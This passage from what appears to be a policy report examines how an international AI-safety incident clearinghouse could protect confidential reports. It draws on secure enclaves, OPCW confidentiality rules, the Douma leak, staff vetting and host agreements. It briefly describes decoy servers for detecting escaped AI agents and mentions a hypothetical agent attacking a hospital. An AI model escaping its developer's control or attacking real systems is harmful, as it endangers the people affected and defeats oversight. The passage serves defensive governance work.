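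The weakness is partly the result of an industry choice. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards enclaves that run faster but give up resistance to physical attack. The older Intel chips that resisted such attacks are no longer on sale, partly because they were slow. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix and proposes certificates that show which organisation manages a machine, so that users can avoid machines in unknown hands. This scheme assumes that the organisation can keep attackers off its own premises.

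It may be reasonable for a company that rents computers from a large cloud provider to rely on the provider's guards. But a clearinghouse needs protection from its host, among others, and a cleaner or engineer recruited by the host's intelligence service could carry out the attack. The host could also cut the power. Asad and colleagues concede that no enclave can guarantee availability against "an adversary who controls the power switch".

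Members would also have to trust the chipmaker. Asad and colleagues write that enclaves replace trust in many parties with trust in one. Researchers have already extracted a master secret from an early generation of AMD's chips, which let them forge the signed statements. Intel and AMD are American companies, so a Chinese lab would rely on keys that an American court might demand. If the clearinghouse used Chinese chips, American labs would have the same worry.

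### Giving everyone the same data

The clearinghouse could also give some of its data to every member at the same time, so that members would have no reason to steal it. The organisation in Vienna that monitors for nuclear tests does this. It operates even though its treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Around 300 monitoring stations and laboratories detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles, and send their data to Vienna. Every member state can have both the raw measurements and the organisation's analysis.

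The organisation leaves its members to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. When North Korea tested a weapon in February 2013, members had a first estimate of the time, place and strength in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. This arrangement protects well against capture, because if a government persuaded the staff to play down an explosion, seismologists in dozens of countries could check the measurements themselves. Members without seismologists still depend on the staff's analysis.

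Equal release does not force anyone to keep contributing. In August 2019, days after an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, several monitoring stations in Russia stopped sending data. Russia said that sending data was voluntary. The other members could at least see that the stations had gone silent, which was itself informative.

A nuclear monitoring station in one country can detect an explosion in another, but the evidence of an AI accident is mostly in the lab's own logs, and labs will not give those to every competitor and government. Some AI safety data could still go to all members at once, starting with the incident definitions that Thurnherr would share by default and the low-risk safety methods that Guest and Williams list. Members could receive details of repaired weaknesses once nobody is running older copies of the model, and totals that cover enough labs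 to hide each lab's contribution. They could also get test results for models already on the market, without the test methods where these could help an attacker.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists alignment methods and evaluation metrics among the things labs could exchange. It also describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's public models in 2025. Any member could run similar tests on a public model, so publishing the results would reveal few secrets.

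Decoy servers would be the closest equivalent to the nuclear monitoring stations. They look like badly protected computers and record whoever tries to break in. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, set some up in 2024 to look for AI agents, and found only a handful of likely ones among a very large number of ordinary attacks. If members ran decoys in many countries and shared all the records, they could notice an escaped agent that its developer had not reported. Decoys would not detect an agent that attacked only real targets, like the one in the hypothetical hospital case.

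The table compares the techniques by the threats they address. An insider here includes a captured head.

| Technique | Outside hacker | Insider | Host that controls the building | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early deletion | Limits what one break-in yields | Leaves fewer old files to pass on | Limits what a raid yields | An intruder who stays can copy new files |
| Removing names | Makes stolen files less useful | Little help if staff dealt with the lab directly | Makes seized files less useful | With few labs, other details give the name away |
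| Splitting the key | Strong for closed files | Nobody can open a file alone, but any reader can leak it | Strong if most custodians live abroad | Lost shares can lock everyone out |
| Private set intersection | No lists at the clearinghouse to steal | No lists to leak | No lists to seize | Dishonest labs can enter guesses |
| Secure enclave | Strong | Strong against administrators, weak if the approved program has a backdoor | Weak | Physical access, and trust in the chipmaker |
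| Equal release | Nothing left to steal | Members can check the staff's analysis | Members have their own copies | Suits only data that rivals may see, and contributors can stop sending it |

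## Which rules on staff, leaders and the host reduce the risks?

Encryption stops protecting a report once an analyst opens it, so from then on the clearinghouse depends on rules about its staff, its head and its host. The fullest public set of such rules belongs to the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation whose Wi-Fi Russian officers tried to intercept in 2018.

### The chemical weapons organisation's rules

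OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants and military sites, where they see much that has nothing to do with weapons. While governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, IAI, an Italian research institute, warned that the treaty could bring the highest risk of losing confidential information ever known in arms control. The negotiators wrote a separate *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which lets OPCW ask for only the minimum information it needs and allows plans or photographs needed only to inspect one plant to stay locked up there. Clearinghouse staff could likewise read a lab's logs at the lab and take away only their conclusions.

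The confidentiality policy published by OPCW (2017) sorts secrets into three levels by the harm a leak would do. The last column suggests what a clearinghouse might put at each level.

| Level | Harm from a leak | OPCW examples | Clearinghouse equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty or a member | General reports on inspections | Yearly totals before publication |
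| Protected | Possibly substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished production methods | Incident reports without the technical fault |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, site plans, customer lists | Unfixed weaknesses, names of people who report |

At the OPCW, the government that supplies a document chooses its classification level, and nobody can change it without that government's written consent. A lab with the same right might mark everything Highly Protected to hide its failures from competitors. The OPCW guards against this by using the level to set how carefully a document is handled, not who may see it. Members get any information the treaty entitles all of them to, whatever its level.

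Nobody has a right to read a file because of their rank. Each job description lists what its holder may see, the organisation records every access, and Highly Protected files require written permission case by case. However, the head makes the final decision on who needs to know, so a captured head could give a friend access to files.

The OPCW must also notify a government at least 30 days before giving an employee access to files about that government's territory. This gives the government time to object, but its intelligence service also learns whom to approach. A clearinghouse could reduce that risk by giving labs an analyst's nationality and former employers but not the name.

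If there are signs of a leak, or a member alleges one, the OPCW's head must investigate, and must explain the delay if the inquiry takes longer than three months. Staff face disciplinary action, and former staff can lose money owed to them. For a serious breach, the head can waive the leaker's immunity so that a national court can try the case, but only if the court has a law that covers the offence. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW asked governments to study this gap in national law, and the experts who drafted the policy in 1995 recommended asking again. A leaker who has gone home to the government that wanted the files has little to fear from a waiver. The annex also frees the OPCW from liability for its staff's leaks, so a company that lost a trade secret could not expect compensation from it.

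A Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between a member state and the organisation over leaks. Its 20 members, four from each of five regions, serve in a personal capacity. The OPCW lists Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian, Iranian and British members for 2023 to 2025, but no American. The commission mainly mediates, and its recommendations are not binding. OPCW (2016) reported in May 2016 that nobody had asked the commission to mediate a dispute since its creation in 1997. There may have been few serious leaks, or governments may have preferred to raise complaints elsewhere.

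### The Douma leak

The regime's best-documented test came from the inquiry into the alleged chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. The OPCW's team reported on 1 March 2019 that someone had probably used a chemical containing chlorine. That May, a website critical of the report published an internal engineering assessment, which argued that someone had more likely placed the two gas cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. This fit the Syrian government's claim that rebels had staged the attack.

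According to OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), investigators interviewed 29 people and blamed two former inspectors, called A and B. Inspector A had helped the team in Damascus without belonging to it. After the team leader told him not to contact outsiders, he engaged university professors to study the cylinders and gave them a USB drive. He said the drive held only public material, but it contained Highly Protected files. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. Inspector B left in August 2018 but went on discussing Highly Protected information with staff.

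Both men refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website. The rules let the OPCW show that both men had broken them, but did not stop Highly Protected files from leaving on a USB drive. Logs record who opened a file, but not what that person did with it. The OPCW then required staff to take training and to declare each year that they understood their duties. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reported that the two might face legal action, but no trial has become public.

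The inquiry's independence was also open to question. The head had defended the report that the leaked document challenged. He put his own deputy, Melono, in charge of the inquiry, with two outside investigators, as she told member governments in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing* (2020). Syria, which had an obvious interest in discrediting the report, sent questions about the inquiry in its *Note Verbal* (Syrian Mission to the OPCW, 2020).

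Russian and Syrian supporters hailed the two men as whistle-blowers, according to *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*. The OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, told reporters that they were "not whistle-blowers" but people whose views the evidence did not support (Daily Herald, 2020). In a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020), a speaker with inside knowledge also rejected the label, but said the team had had serious doubts about whether a chemical attack had happened. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The leaked assessment was therefore probably wrong, but an inquiry into breaches of secrecy could not determine that.

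Some analysts at a clearinghouse will think a grade is wrong, and some of them will be right. The rules could let them attach a written dissent to the file and send it to an inspector who does not report to the clearinghouse's head. This would not satisfy everyone, but anyone who then leaked would have a weaker excuse.

### Staff

If the clearinghouse vets its own staff, no government can veto an analyst. But it can check only degrees, finances, past employers and references, and those checks can miss a spy. Sergey Cherkasov, the Russian who posed as a Brazilian intern, had a real degree and a sincere reference. To catch someone like him, the clearinghouse would need tips from intelligence services, but a service might invent an accusation against an exile it disliked. Applicants should therefore hear the substance of any accusation and be able to reply, although a service that wants to protect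 its source may then withhold the tip.

Banning secondment would remove the people whose next promotion depends most directly on a government, but the clearinghouse would lose some expertise. In the 1990s the UN's peacekeeping department relied heavily on officers lent for free, mostly by rich governments. Poorer members objected that this gave the lenders too much influence, and the General Assembly ended the practice by early 1999. A UN review the next year found 32 military officers at headquarters supporting 27,000 troops. A clearinghouse could instead accept seconded staff for work such as training and standards, but keep them away from grading and the list that matches reports to labs. The same limits should apply to engineers on loan from labs.

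Rotation limits how long a recruited analyst remains useful to the service that recruited them, but it increases the number of people who know secrets. Filling twelve analyst posts for ten years would take 24 people on five-year contracts or 60 on two-year contracts. Rotation also sends people back to the job market, where the labs could hire them. The OPCW has traditionally limited most staff to seven years. Both inspectors in the Douma case had left after long careers there and come back at a lower grade. In March 2025 the OPCW's council amended the policy to allow rehiring in exceptional cases, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). The change suggests that members had felt the loss of experience.

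The closest precedent for paired review by nationals of rival states is the agency that Brazil and Argentina created in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. The two countries were already ending their rivalry, so the agency shows that the method can work, but not that it can create trust.

At a clearinghouse, an American and a Chinese analyst could review each report together. If 300 reports a year each take an analyst two days, single review needs about three analysts and paired review between five and six. Pairing would make grades harder to manipulate, but it would also make files easier to steal, because a national of each rival state would see every report.

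When analysts work in pairs, one signature should be enough to send a warning, but two should be required to release a file or lower a grade. Suppose each analyst has an independent 5 percent chance of acting for a government that wants to suppress a warning. If both must approve the warning, the chance that it is blocked is 9.75 percent, almost double the chance with one analyst. If either can send it, the chance falls to 0.25 percent. Releasing a file or lowering a grade carries the opposite risk, that one corrupt analyst will act alone, so requiring both signatures is safer.

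Pairing also conflicts with fair recruitment. If eight of 12 analysts had to be American or Chinese, all other countries would share the remaining four posts. The OPCW has had an action plan on geographical representation since 2023, and Bangladesh and India spoke when members reviewed it in November 2025. A broader rule, such as pairing any two analysts whose home states are not allies, would leave more posts for other countries. But China and the United States might each want one of their own citizens to see every case about their labs.

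### Leaders

The OPCW's head serves a four-year term and can serve a second. Sabrina Dallafior Matter of Switzerland began her term in July 2026. A head who can be reappointed has a reason to please powerful members before the vote. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court serves a single nine-year term, which removes this incentive but leaves members stuck with a poor choice for longer.

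A single term also does not protect a leader from dismissal. In 2000 the OPCW's members unanimously gave their first head, José Bustani, a second term. In April 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and called a special session, which removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation, because inspections there could have weakened the case for war. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. A clearinghouse's statutes could allow dismissal only for listed kinds of misconduct, and only after an outside panel finds the misconduct proven.

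Two directors, one American and one Chinese, could each stop the other from favouring a government, but their disagreements could also stop the clearinghouse from doing anything. The US Federal Election Commission has six members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to act. It has often deadlocked over whether to pursue a case. The World Trade Organization needs consensus to appoint its appeal judges, and since December 2019 the appeal body has been unable to hear cases because the United States blocked new appointments.

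A clearinghouse could require both directors' signatures only for a short list of decisions, such as appointing the head of grading, changing the definition of a serious incident or releasing a full file. If the directors still disagreed after two days, a chair from a third country could decide. That chair would become the person most worth capturing, so the post should probably rotate every few months.

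A clearinghouse could require its leaders and graders to publish their conflicts of interest, including shares, past employers and any job talks with a lab. This would go further than the UN, where senior officials file financial declarations in confidence and can choose whether to publish a summary. A disclosure rule would deter fewer recruits than a rule that they must sell their shares. Many experienced lab employees hold shares worth a great deal, and having to sell would drive some of them away.

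The OPCW's internal oversight office audits the secrecy rules separately from the unit that runs them, but its yearly report goes to members through the organization's head, who adds comments. A clearinghouse's inspector should send reports directly to all members at the same time, particularly if they concern the head. The inspector would need access to nearly everything, which would make them an attractive target for spies.

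Majority voting, which the OPCW uses, is another way out of deadlock. In November 2025 China, Iran and Russia dissociated themselves from the organisation's annual report, but the members adopted it anyway. Russia also stood for a seat on the governing council and lost, while Ukraine won one of the three available seats. Majority voting works for the OPCW because states have a treaty duty to declare their chemicals. If reporting to a clearinghouse were voluntary, a government that kept losing votes could tell its labs to stop filing.

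### The host, the servers and the money

A headquarters agreement for a clearinghouse should protect its data on any server, including rented ones and backups. If the host refuses to take part in arbitration, an outside official should be able to appoint the missing arbitrator so that the case can proceed. The agreement should also let the organisation leave with its archives and equipment, and keep staff visas valid for perhaps a year after the organisation gives notice that it is leaving. The International Labour Organization kept working after it moved from Geneva to Montreal in 1940 with only a few dozen staff, so a small body can survive such a move. A host that has decided to break the agreement can still stop the organisation from leaving, but it would have to do so openly.

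Less serious problems would rarely be worth an arbitration, so they need a routine forum. Since 2006 the OPCW has had a committee on relations with its host country, where members can raise complaints before they become disputes.

An organisation can also keep a copy of its records beyond the host's reach. Estonia, which borders Russia and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, signed an agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017 to keep copies of its most important state databases in a Luxembourg data centre. Luxembourg promised to treat the space holding the servers much like an embassy, so its officials may not enter or search it without Estonia's consent. If an attack disabled the systems in Estonia, the state could keep operating from the copies.

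For a clearinghouse, such a "data embassy" would mainly keep data available. But every full copy is another target, and Luxembourg could still cut the power or tap the line. Estonia relied on a friendly government in the same alliances, and a clearinghouse with American and Chinese members might struggle to find a similar host.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has extensive legal protection even though it is a private Swiss association. Switzerland agreed in 1993 to treat its premises and archives as inviolable, and many other countries have similar agreements with it. Its delegates visit prisoners and tell the authorities in confidence what they find. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to let prosecutors call one of its former interpreters as a witness, ruling that international law entitled the committee to keep its information secret. Governments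 accepted this right after more than a century of experience with the committee. A new clearinghouse would have to obtain it by treaty.

The legal protection of the International Committee of the Red Cross did not keep hackers out of its servers. In November 2021 they got in through a flaw the committee had not yet patched, and reached data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people, many of them separated from their families. The committee noticed about 70 days later, on 18 January 2022, and told the public the next day. Going public could not recover the data, but it let Red Cross societies warn the people affected.

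International organisations usually decide for themselves when to disclose a breach. Under European Union law, companies have 72 hours to tell a regulator after they learn that personal data has leaked, and a similar rule binds the EU's own institutions. The OPCW must notify the states involved immediately, but only once its head decides to investigate. A clearinghouse's deadlines could run from the first reasonable suspicion of a breach, with 24 hours to warn labs whose files may be affected and 72 hours to tell all members.

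Some of these early warnings would be false alarms, and some would tip off an intruder before technicians could shut them out. The rules could let the inspector give written approval for a short delay. Labs might well prefer three false alarms a year to the months of silence that followed the break-in at the UN in Geneva.

The last of these protections concerns funding. If the largest donor pays 60 percent of the budget and leaves, a reserve worth six months of spending covers the gap for ten months. With a cap of 20 percent per donor, the same reserve lasts two and a half years. Pledges for four or five years would also stop a donor from reconsidering its funding before every annual report. A cap may leave the budget smaller, and it doesn't help if several donors cut together. The International Committee of the Red Cross has many government donors, and in late 2025 it still announced a 17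 percent cut to its next budget. A clearinghouse could also copy the OPCW's special fund for cybersecurity and physical security, so that a budget shortfall would not delay security repairs.

### Four earlier cases

The table applies these rules to four failures from earlier sections.

| Case | Prevented? | Detected? | Harm limited? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hack of the aviation agency ICAO, 2016 | No | Perhaps months earlier, by an independent inspector | Yes, by a disclosure deadline |
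| Interpol's Moldovan scheme | Some deletions, by requiring two signatures | Probably, by checking access records | Partly |
| American access to SWIFT's payment records | The open demands, by keeping no copy in the United States | Yes, by a duty to report demands | Yes |
| Rigged machines from Crypto AG | No | Only if the host had reported what it knew | Very little |

ICAO's main failure was not acting on a warning from its own antivirus software. An inspector who checked such alerts and reported to all members would have made the warning harder to ignore. A deadline for reporting breaches would have had less effect on staff who were allegedly hiding their mistakes, because it applies only once someone admits a breach. Once ICAO knew, though, a deadline would have forced it to warn the governments whose officials visited its website.

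Vetting Interpol's own staff would not have covered the people who work in its national bureaus. The OPCW requires governments to name, on request, the people they have given its confidential information to. A similar rule at Interpol, combined with access records, might have shown that the same few officers kept looking up notices unrelated to their cases. Requiring two signatures to delete a notice could stop a single bribed official from deleting it, but not from telling a fugitive that it exists.

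SWIFT had no treaty immunity, so its best protection against the US Treasury's subpoenas would have been to keep no copy of its data in Virginia. This would not have stopped the NSA from secretly reading the data, as it allegedly did. A duty to tell customers about the subpoenas might have conflicted with American secrecy rules, so a clearinghouse would need a treaty clause that overrides such rules.

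Crypto AG is the hardest case for these rules, because its customers bought the machines willingly and a clause obliging the host to warn them would probably have failed. The clearinghouse would do better to buy ordinary equipment through several dealers without saying who it is for, and to use encryption software whose code both its American and Chinese engineers can inspect.
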